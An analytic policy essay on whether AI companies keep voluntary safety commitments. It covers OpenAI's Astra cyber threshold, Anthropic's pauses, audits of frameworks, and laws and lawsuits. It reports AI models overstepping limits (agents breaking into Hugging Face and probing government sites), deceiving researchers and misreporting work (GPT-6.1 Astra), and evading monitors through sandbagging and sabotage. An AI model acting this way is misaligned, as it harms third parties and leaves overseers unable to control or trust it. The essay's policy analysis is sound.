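On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

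At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and must halt development until it has specified them. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI introduced stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's decision to continue other work on Astra fits a defensible reading of the rule, since it had specified its controls and stopped the work that fell short of them.

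OpenAI published the finding a day after reaching it, while the result was still uncertain. It treated the borderline result as if the model had crossed the threshold, whereas sceptics of early promises would expect a company to use the uncertainty as a reason to carry on.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. It had tested the model on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra exploited them far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High, and found two previously unknown flaws. In another test, it built a complete attack on a well-defended browser. The attack ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

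OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. The model was still rated Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

The release did not break the promise, which allows OpenAI to release a Critical model once its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. In tests that used jailbreaks to get help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also initially limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

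However, the threshold specified when OpenAI should act but not how much protection was enough. OpenAI was still planning to update its framework in August, so in the same summer it both worked out the standard for Critical models and judged that Astra had met it. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. This does not show that Astra would do so in ordinary use without being told to, but it weakens one of the safeguards OpenAI was relying on.

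Astra is still the OpenAI case that best fits "triggered and kept." OpenAI changed what it did with a valuable model because of the threshold, although it alone decided when the changes were sufficient.

### Delays the threshold did not cause

OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, mainly because of a security incident rather than the threshold. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI stopped training its latest models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, while it made its training systems more secure. The pause began before the company reached its finding about Astra.

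*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the finding led OpenAI to extend its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools and to require its strictest security for the model. On 18 August, many tasks involving Astra were still on hold because they did not yet meet that standard. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, citing both the break-in and the evidence about Astra.

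OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power the monitored models used, and said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure for lost revenue, so outsiders cannot tell how much the threshold alone cost the company.

OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites that summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). One group had found keys for accessing Department of Education data, though the agents gathered only public information. Agents had also taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". As in July,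 it was responding to incidents, and it did not mention a threshold in the statement Condon quotes.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. But in internal tests, the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

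Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against the model's unauthorized behavior. NPR called the decision a delay, while AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the company would not release the model at all.

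OpenAI announced this the day before its annual developer conference, where a major new model would have been welcome, so the decision is stronger evidence of restraint than a delay in a little-noticed project would be. But Jain referred to a "bar" without tying it to a published threshold. The framework may still have influenced the decision, since OpenAI requires protection against unauthorized actions by models at the Critical level, and a successor to Astra would presumably also be at that level.

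OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Customers do not want a model that lies about its work or opens their apps without permission, so ordinary quality control might have led to the same decision. A company would find it harder to hold back a model that served its customers well but could also help a terrorist.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic announced two delays on 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its general commitment to pause. One was to pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The other was to the general release of new models that were ready or nearly ready.

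In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation of the first delay. Anthropic had "recently decided" that it needed better security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) before training its next generation of models, so it postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory.

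CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on the second delay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also restricted its own staff's use of one new model while it continued testing.

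Both decisions look more like judgements made at the time than the result of a threshold written in advance. Amodei described a standard that Anthropic had recently raised, and did not attribute either delay to a model crossing a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called the company's actions voluntary first steps that it hoped "to formalize over time". The old policy may have helped indirectly by pushing Anthropic to build classifiers, which staff could then see were not good enough for the next models.

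Anthropic also limited access to its Mythos models. A developer gives up less by limiting access than by withholding a model entirely, because selected customers can still pay to use it.

### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of safety

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller safety benefit. Using its model, the group estimated that the six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which it thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

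Two to three days is about 5% to 7% of the 42-day delay. The gap is so large because Anthropic did not stop its other research, and its staff could keep improving their methods and use them when pretraining began.

Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The AI Futures Project expects the wait to matter more if the company keeps doing it as AI takes over more of AI research. In the project's model, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Repeating a short wait for every model could therefore achieve more than a single longer delay.

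These estimates measure the benefit to the public, which can be small even when a company gives up a lot. Anthropic could lose customers to a rival during a six-week delay even if the delay barely postponed dangerous AI. Although the figures give good reason to doubt that the delay made the world much safer, they are only weak evidence that Anthropic did not make a sacrifice.

Investors' reaction is more relevant to what Anthropic sacrificed by delaying. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, after raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may have thought that caution would improve the company's reputation or help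 it avoid an expensive accident. However, there were also unconfirmed rumors that weekend of a breakthrough at Anthropic in using AI to defeat encryption, so the rise does not show that investors approved of the delay.

Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Reassigning staff takes more commitment than postponing a start date, although the company could later move them back.

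Zvi Mowshowitz, who had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever accepted a long and costly pause, remained unconvinced. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he wrote that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it no choice.

### Pressure from governments, rivals and staff

Outside pressure makes it hard to tell how much these companies would have done on their own. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, writes that the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. A company that expects the government to block a model gives up less by withholding it, because it might not be able to sell the model anyway.

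Government pressure was mixed, however. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra a few days later, so it was not simply following the president's wishes. But lawmakers were urging developers to slow down, and the White House had invited AI executives to a meeting the next day.

Competition usually pushes companies to release sooner. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That pressure may have eased in September, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow its progress. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh.

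OpenAI's work on Astra in August came before those public agreements, so it is better evidence than the later decisions that a company will slow down alone. But OpenAI was then dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, and another serious incident would have been very damaging. In the earlier model of the decision, the break-in probably raised h, the harm the developer itself expected to bear.

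By November, Anthropic faced criticism from people who had once supported it. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. This criticism may have influenced Anthropic even without a written promise. If so, outside scrutiny can encourage restraint, but that scrutiny may fade when public attention moves on.

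### Delay is easier when the weights stay private

OpenAI could release Astra after 27 days because it had safeguards to add in the meantime. Most of those safeguards would be useless if the weights were published.

| Safeguard for Astra | If OpenAI had published the weights |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse dangerous hacking requests | Users could train the refusals away |
| Stricter refusals for suspicious accounts | Lost, because a downloaded model needs no account |
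| Classifiers that block misuse and look for patterns across conversations | Lost, unless users chose to run them |
| Monitoring that stops unauthorized actions by the model | Lost, unless users chose to run it |
| Limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities | Lost, because everyone would have the full model |
| Training the model to stay within its assigned task | Kept by users who want it, but attackers could remove it |

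The final row is an important exception. Most people who download a model want it to follow instructions, so they have no reason to remove training that makes it do so. An open-weight developer whose model had the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra could delay release, correct the faults and give most users a safer model. Delay is much less useful against deliberate misuse, because an attacker will remove whatever protection the developer adds.

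Closed developers also give up less by holding a model back. The high-stakes developer in the earlier model would gain 200 from publishing, bear 20 of the resulting harm itself and lose 10 by breaking its word. If its gain arrives evenly over a year, it forgoes about 15 by waiting 27 days for safeguards, less than the 30 it would lose by publishing immediately, so it waits. An open-weight developer with no safeguard that survives release would have to give up all 200, so it publishes. The difference between what the two give up is smaller if the open-weight developer can sell access instead, or if the closed one loses customers to a rival while it waits.

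Anthropic's delay is even less comparable, because one of its main purposes was to protect the next model's weights from theft. An open-weight developer gives its weights to everyone, so to get a similar benefit from a delay, it would have to make the model itself less dangerous. It could, for example, filter the training data and retrain from scratch, but that would probably take much longer than six weeks.

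An open-weight developer could help defenders by briefly delaying the release of a model's weights. During the delay, it could host the model privately and let software companies use it to find and fix flaws, much as OpenAI gave selected testers early access to Astra's most advanced abilities. This would reduce the damage when the weights became public, but it would not protect organizations that were slow to install the fixes, and attackers could still use the model to look for flaws in software written later.

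OpenAI's conduct with Astra is good evidence that a written threshold can make a company slow down when it has a way to continue safely. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the same threshold meant never publishing the model.

No confirmed case is known of a developer holding back a planned release of weights because a model reached a written threshold. Meta's decision to keep the original Muse Spark closed comes closest, but Meta also had a commercial reason, and it is unclear whether the company ever intended to publish that version. DeepSeek may provide a clearer test, but it announced its rule only in December 2026.

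## What audits of voluntary commitments have found

Researchers have also scored AI companies on many voluntary promises at once. The scores are mostly low, but they mainly measure what companies have published about themselves. No audit has measured how often a company withholds weights it wants to release, because there are hardly any such cases.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as safety testing, watermarking and model weight security. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how far the sixteen companies had visibly kept these commitments by the end of 2024.

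The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House's wording. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A missing point means that the team found no public proof of compliance, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly on what they were doing.

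Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues report the average score as both 17% and 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores zero in their summary and 100% in their results table. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero.

The commitment was to protect proprietary and unreleased weights from theft, so the ten zero scores do not mean that those companies published weights they had promised to keep private. Some of the signatories hardly develop models, and others may have good reason not to describe their defences. Meta was among the companies that scored zero. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had also marked it down on securing weights in an earlier assessment, and linked that result to Meta's support for open release. An auditor who treats openness as poor security will mark down every open-weight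 developer, even those whose models are harmless.

The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images. Half of the companies made no models that produce either, so they received full marks without having had an occasion to break the commitment. Excluding those cases lowers the average across all the commitments only from 53% to 50%, because they affect just four of the 30 indicators. A similar correction to a score for withholding weights would remove nearly every case.

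The companies that signed first averaged 69%, and those that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the gap is due more to which companies signed early than to the effect of signing. Downs and colleagues found the same selection problem in treaties.

### Scoring the frameworks

METR compared twelve safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine set capability thresholds, but only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. NVIDIA and xAI are among the five that do not, although both publish model weights. The omission matters more for open models because attackers can retrain them.

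METR's table counts a vague promise the same as a firm one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve companies' frameworks for detail and firmness, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave less credit for commitments worded with "may" than for those worded with "will".

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. But a company that copied the best clause on each subject from its peers would score 51%, so the strict standard does not explain the whole shortfall.

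On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that companies with weaker models can promise more because they face less pressure to act on their promises.

Nine of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. They were much vaguer about what would make them stop, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

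Stelling and colleagues also tracked two revisions. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. This sequence closely matches what sceptics of early promises predict, although the thresholds appeared only in a draft and xAI did not publish Grok 4's weights.

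Google DeepMind presented the other revision, from September 2025, as a clarification. Stelling and colleagues found that it made several terms less precise. The earlier threshold for automating AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, while the new one referred only to "historical rates". They also found that the September revision already let the company weigh rivals' models in its release decisions, months before the April 2026 version.

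The scoring team acknowledges that a company can earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch anything, and for promises it does not keep. The team works for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Anthropic's winning score was for its May 2025 policy, which included the commitment to pause that the company dropped nine months later.

### Scoring conduct

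The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. No company scored higher than a C+.

The table compares the three scorings for some of the larger developers. A dash means that the company was not included.

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Framework text, 2025 | Safety practices, June 2026 (out of 4.3) |
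|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | – | 16% | 0.65 |

The companies rank in a broadly similar order in each audit, but the scores give very different impressions. Depending on the audit, a reader could conclude that Google had kept three-quarters of its promises or that it had promised a fifth of what it should.

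The institute's experts judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. They were clearly right about Anthropic but too harsh on Meta, whose 2026 framework softened the headings more than the conditions.

The grades depend heavily on judgement because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute also cannot verify what companies report. It campaigns as well, and two of its 37 indicators concern its own activities: whether a company answered its survey, and whether the company endorsed its call to prohibit superintelligence for now. On safety frameworks, xAI received a D for its published framework, slightly above the D- given to Z.AI and Alibaba, which had not published one.

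### Which open-weight developers published a framework

Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, including four that joined after the summit. The table covers ten of them that publish weights. Its third column lists the terms most relevant to open release, because few frameworks have a separate rule for it.

| Company | Framework first published | Terms that bear on open release | Weights withheld under it |
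|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Fine-tune a model to find its dangerous abilities before publishing it; no High model without sufficient safeguards | None known |
| Google | May 2024 | Can accept weaker security if the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks | None known |
| Meta | February 2025 | Train a copy in each dangerous field before publishing; reduce risk to moderate | Muse Spark, though Meta also had commercial reasons |
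| Microsoft | Early 2025 | Protection of weights; conditions for halting deployment | None known |
| NVIDIA | Early 2025 | Protection of weights; conditions for halting development but not deployment | None known |
| G42 | Early 2025 | Protection of weights; conditions for halting deployment | None known |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | Protection of weights; conditions for halting deployment | None known |
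| Mistral AI | None by June 2026 | – | No framework to apply |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | – | No framework to apply |
| Z.AI | None by June 2026 | – | No framework to apply, but it delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 |

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no framework. They are the last three in the table plus 01.AI, MiniMax and Inflection AI. All except Inflection are known for publishing weights. Scores based on published frameworks therefore leave out several companies for which a promise to withhold weights would matter most. If Stelling and colleagues had counted the six as zeros, their median would have fallen from 18% to 13.5%.

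Mistral had promised a framework by February 2025 and still had none sixteen months later. In the meantime it continued to publish models, including Mistral Medium 3.5. ConductAtlas, which tracks licence terms, dates that model's terms to 28 April 2026. Writing a framework is far easier than giving up a release, so a company that fails to write one gives little reason to expect that it would withhold a model. But publishing a framework on time is only weak evidence that a company would do so.

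On 14 August 2026, Z.AI said it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. By October, Lambert was ranking GLM-5.3 among the strongest open models, so Z.AI had released the weights by then.

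Z.AI had reasons to release the model quickly. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, judged that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. CAISI also put Z.AI's market value in July at $65 billion, more than 600 times the company's 2025 revenue, so investors were paying for expected growth. Given these pressures, even a short delay is some evidence that Z.AI took the danger seriously.

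However, Z.AI had published no threshold that would have required the delay or determined when it should end. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports that the company improved the model's coding and its ability to work as an agent solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Because GLM-5.2 was already public, a well-equipped team could have attempted something similar without waiting for the new weights.

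### Too few tests to count

Auditors can easily check whether a company has published a framework or appointed a risk officer. Restraint is harder to score because it is often invisible and few promises have faced a real test.

More promises do not solve this problem. If each promise had a one-in-four chance of failing, ten developers who each faced such a test would still all withhold the weights about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). With no confirmed success so far, the record can't rule out even a very high failure rate.

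The audits are better evidence about companies' habits, showing that companies tend to write procedures more readily than limits and that they leave the final judgement to their own executives.

### Responsible Care

Pollution researchers can measure results for both companies that made a promise and companies that did not, while auditors of AI companies lack such a measure. American law requires many factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox used these reports in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) to evaluate Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association launched after the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal.

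Members of the association had to adopt the programme's codes for safety and environmental management. From 1987 to 1996, the period King and Lenox studied, the association did not require outside checks on compliance or punish members that fell short. Members' emissions fell, but King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme had sped up the improvement, and some evidence that members were improving more slowly than comparable companies outside it.

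A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared members' plants with similar ones owned by non-members and estimated that participation had raised plants' pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% on average. Members may have felt less pressure to clean up once the programme had improved their reputation.

Sanctions also seem to affect who signs. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found that more polluting companies tended to join those without explicit sanctions, while a forestry programme that could expel members attracted cleaner companies. The careless developer in the earlier model of the decision had the same reason to sign as the polluting companies.

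The comparison with AI is imperfect because chemical companies had to make gradual improvements at many plants, whereas a developer may face a single decision about one valuable model, with far more people watching. King and Lenox could also have underestimated the programme's effect if it prompted non-members to improve. Even so, Responsible Care is a warning against judging a promise by how many companies sign it or how many procedures they adopt, since it was doing well by both measures.

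### Europe's conditional 30%

The European Union's climate policy is a closer parallel to promises that depend on competitors. In March 2007 its leaders committed the union to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2020. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

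Countries had no fixed test for whether their climate pledges were "comparable", and the answer depended on the baseline year. Before the 2009 Copenhagen conference, the United States proposed a cut of about 17% by 2020, compared with Europe's 20%, but the American figure was relative to 2005, after years of rising emissions. It amounted to only about 4% below the 1990 level. AI developers face the same difficulty when they compare their safeguards with a rival's, because each can choose the measure that favours its case.

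The offer was also too small to change other countries' plans. The extra ten percentage points would have cut emissions by a little over half a billion tonnes a year, or about 1% of the world total. Other governments had also made their higher targets conditional. Japan's offer of 25%, for example, depended on a deal that included all the major economies. When every government waits for the others, they can all sincerely offer to do more and none of them has to do it.

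The European Union never moved to the 30% target. In 2010 the European Commission reported that the recession had made deeper emissions cuts much cheaper, but some governments, notably Poland's, resisted going further. The lower cost was a good reason to reconsider the target, but it didn't meet the condition for moving to it, which depended only on what other countries did.

The European Union's emissions were about 24% below the 1990 level in 2019 and just over 30% below it in 2020, when the pandemic cut travel and industry. Someone who saw only the 2020 figure might think the EU had accepted the higher target. Similarly, a developer that keeps an AI model closed for commercial reasons can appear to be keeping a promise to withhold its weights.

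Europe did meet its unconditional target, which was legally binding. AI companies' current offers are more like the conditional part. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms. None committed to acting first, and their proposals did not settle what would trigger a pause or who would decide whether the others had complied.

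## What law and outside evaluators add

Until recently, a developer that broke its own framework risked little beyond bad publicity. New laws, consumer-protection cases and outside evaluators have each increased the penalty for doing so, which is c in the earlier model. But most of these pressures take effect only after a release, when published weights can no longer be recalled.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

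The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. Developers must explain how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside assessors, but they choose the thresholds themselves. New York's RAISE Act has a similar design, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

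The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, so any fine would be for breaching the Act, not the Code. Developers that sign the Code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer discloses | Its framework, and a summary of its risk assessments for each new model | Its framework, broadly as in California | Its framework and a report on each model go to the EU's AI Office; the public may get only summaries |
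| May it rewrite the framework? | Yes, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, broadly as in California | Yes, if it informs the AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement | Two public accusations against OpenAI; no known penalty | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Power to fine these developers began in August 2026 |

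Two definitions in SB 53 suit open weights well. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes it available to others for "use, modification, copying", which plainly includes publishing the weights. The Seoul signatories left that point to interpretation. The law also excludes dangers from information that people can already find, but only if they can find it outside an AI model. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion merely because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers.

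But SB 53 misses some important open models. It requires a framework only from companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which works out to well below 10²⁶ operations. Z.AI probably falls outside the rule, since CAISI's figures imply that its 2025 revenue was little more than $100 million.

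A company can follow Europe's Code without giving the public a promise to check, because signatories send their frameworks to the regulator. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, while Mistral reportedly committed to it, according to Özcan and colleagues. Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026.

### The first accusations

The first dispute over SB 53 was about how to interpret OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required. The model was OpenAI's first to reach High in cybersecurity, and the safeguards were meant to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

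OpenAI replied that it owed these safeguards only if a High model could also work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its wording "ambiguous" and clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes for one. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the original wording was clear.

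OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but it explained the condition only when it released a model that needed the exception. An open-weight developer could do the same, and people would have downloaded the model before a court decided what the framework meant.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI a second time, saying it had released Astra without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny any investigation into the first accusation.

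California's SB 53 did not cover the most serious incident of the year, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one caused neither. OpenAI originally opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it a month after disclosing the break-in, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

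SB 53's whistleblower protections may matter more than its fines. The law bars companies from punishing staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. A tester would know if executives had ignored a bad result or skipped a promised test, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out unless an employee reported it.

### Seventeen hours of revenue

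A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for SB 53's framework rule to apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day. It would take in enough to cover the largest fine for one violation in less than 18 hours. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would do so in about 26 minutes. A court could find several violations in one release, but it would have to find hundreds before the fines mattered much to the larger company.

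The European maximum is much more serious, because 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days' worth. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, but a release that raised annual profit by more than that would pay for the fine within a year. The company would also consider that it might not be fined. If it saw a one-in-five chance of the full fine, the expected penalty would be $120 million.

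Companies may obey a law even if its fines are small, because a public finding that they broke their word could drive away customers and staff. But the fines alone are far too small to make a developer give up a valuable release.

### The reward for promising less

A duty to follow its own framework also gives a company a reason to weaken it, because precise promises are better for the public but riskier for the company. Suppose one developer promises not to publish any model that scores above 70% on a particular biology test, and another promises to use its "holistic judgment". If both publish a model that scores 75%, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that it judged the risk acceptable.

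Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires companies, at minimum, to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company may change its plan whenever it likes. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends the general approach of letting companies design their own safety practices and having government bodies check their claims, partly because companies have much of the expertise. Like Karnofsky, it warns against writing an early mistake into law. These are better reasons to keep the choice of tests flexible than to let a company move its threshold shortly before a release.

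Companies can also separate what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in May 2026.

Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legally enforced document has an advantage. If every ambitious goal became a legal duty, Anthropic's lawyers would probably advise it to set fewer of them, and the voluntary policy leaves room for Risk Reports that no law requires in that form. The drawback is that readers may assume the state enforces the voluntary policy, which is the better known of the two. SB 53 does limit what Anthropic can say in that policy, because it also bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. But the law exempts reasonable statements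 made in good faith, so a sincere promise that the company later changes would often be exempt.

### Treating a broken promise as deception

If a company attracts customers by describing safeguards it does not use, a prosecutor can call that deception under consumer-protection law, no matter where the company chose to publish the description.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law in its caption, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also writes that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that Bonta was singling it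 out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. This could deter a company far more than a fixed fine, because the penalty would grow with the profit from breaking the promise. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, seeks up to $10,000 per violation under the state's deceptive practices law (PPC Land, 2026). If a court counted 100,000 deceived customers as separate violations, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion.

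The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law nationally, is also investigating. CBS News reported that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that it later sought testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it does not need a new AI law. A broad federal bill had still not passed Congress in mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

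None of these cases has established that breaking a safety framework is deception, and a promise about the future is harder to challenge in court than a false claim about the present. If Meta had falsely claimed to have tested a retrained copy of a model, a prosecutor would have a straightforward argument. A company that openly drops a commitment before releasing anything, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, has a much better defence. SB 53 encourages companies to promise less, and the threat of such cases may do the same.

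### Evaluators inside the company

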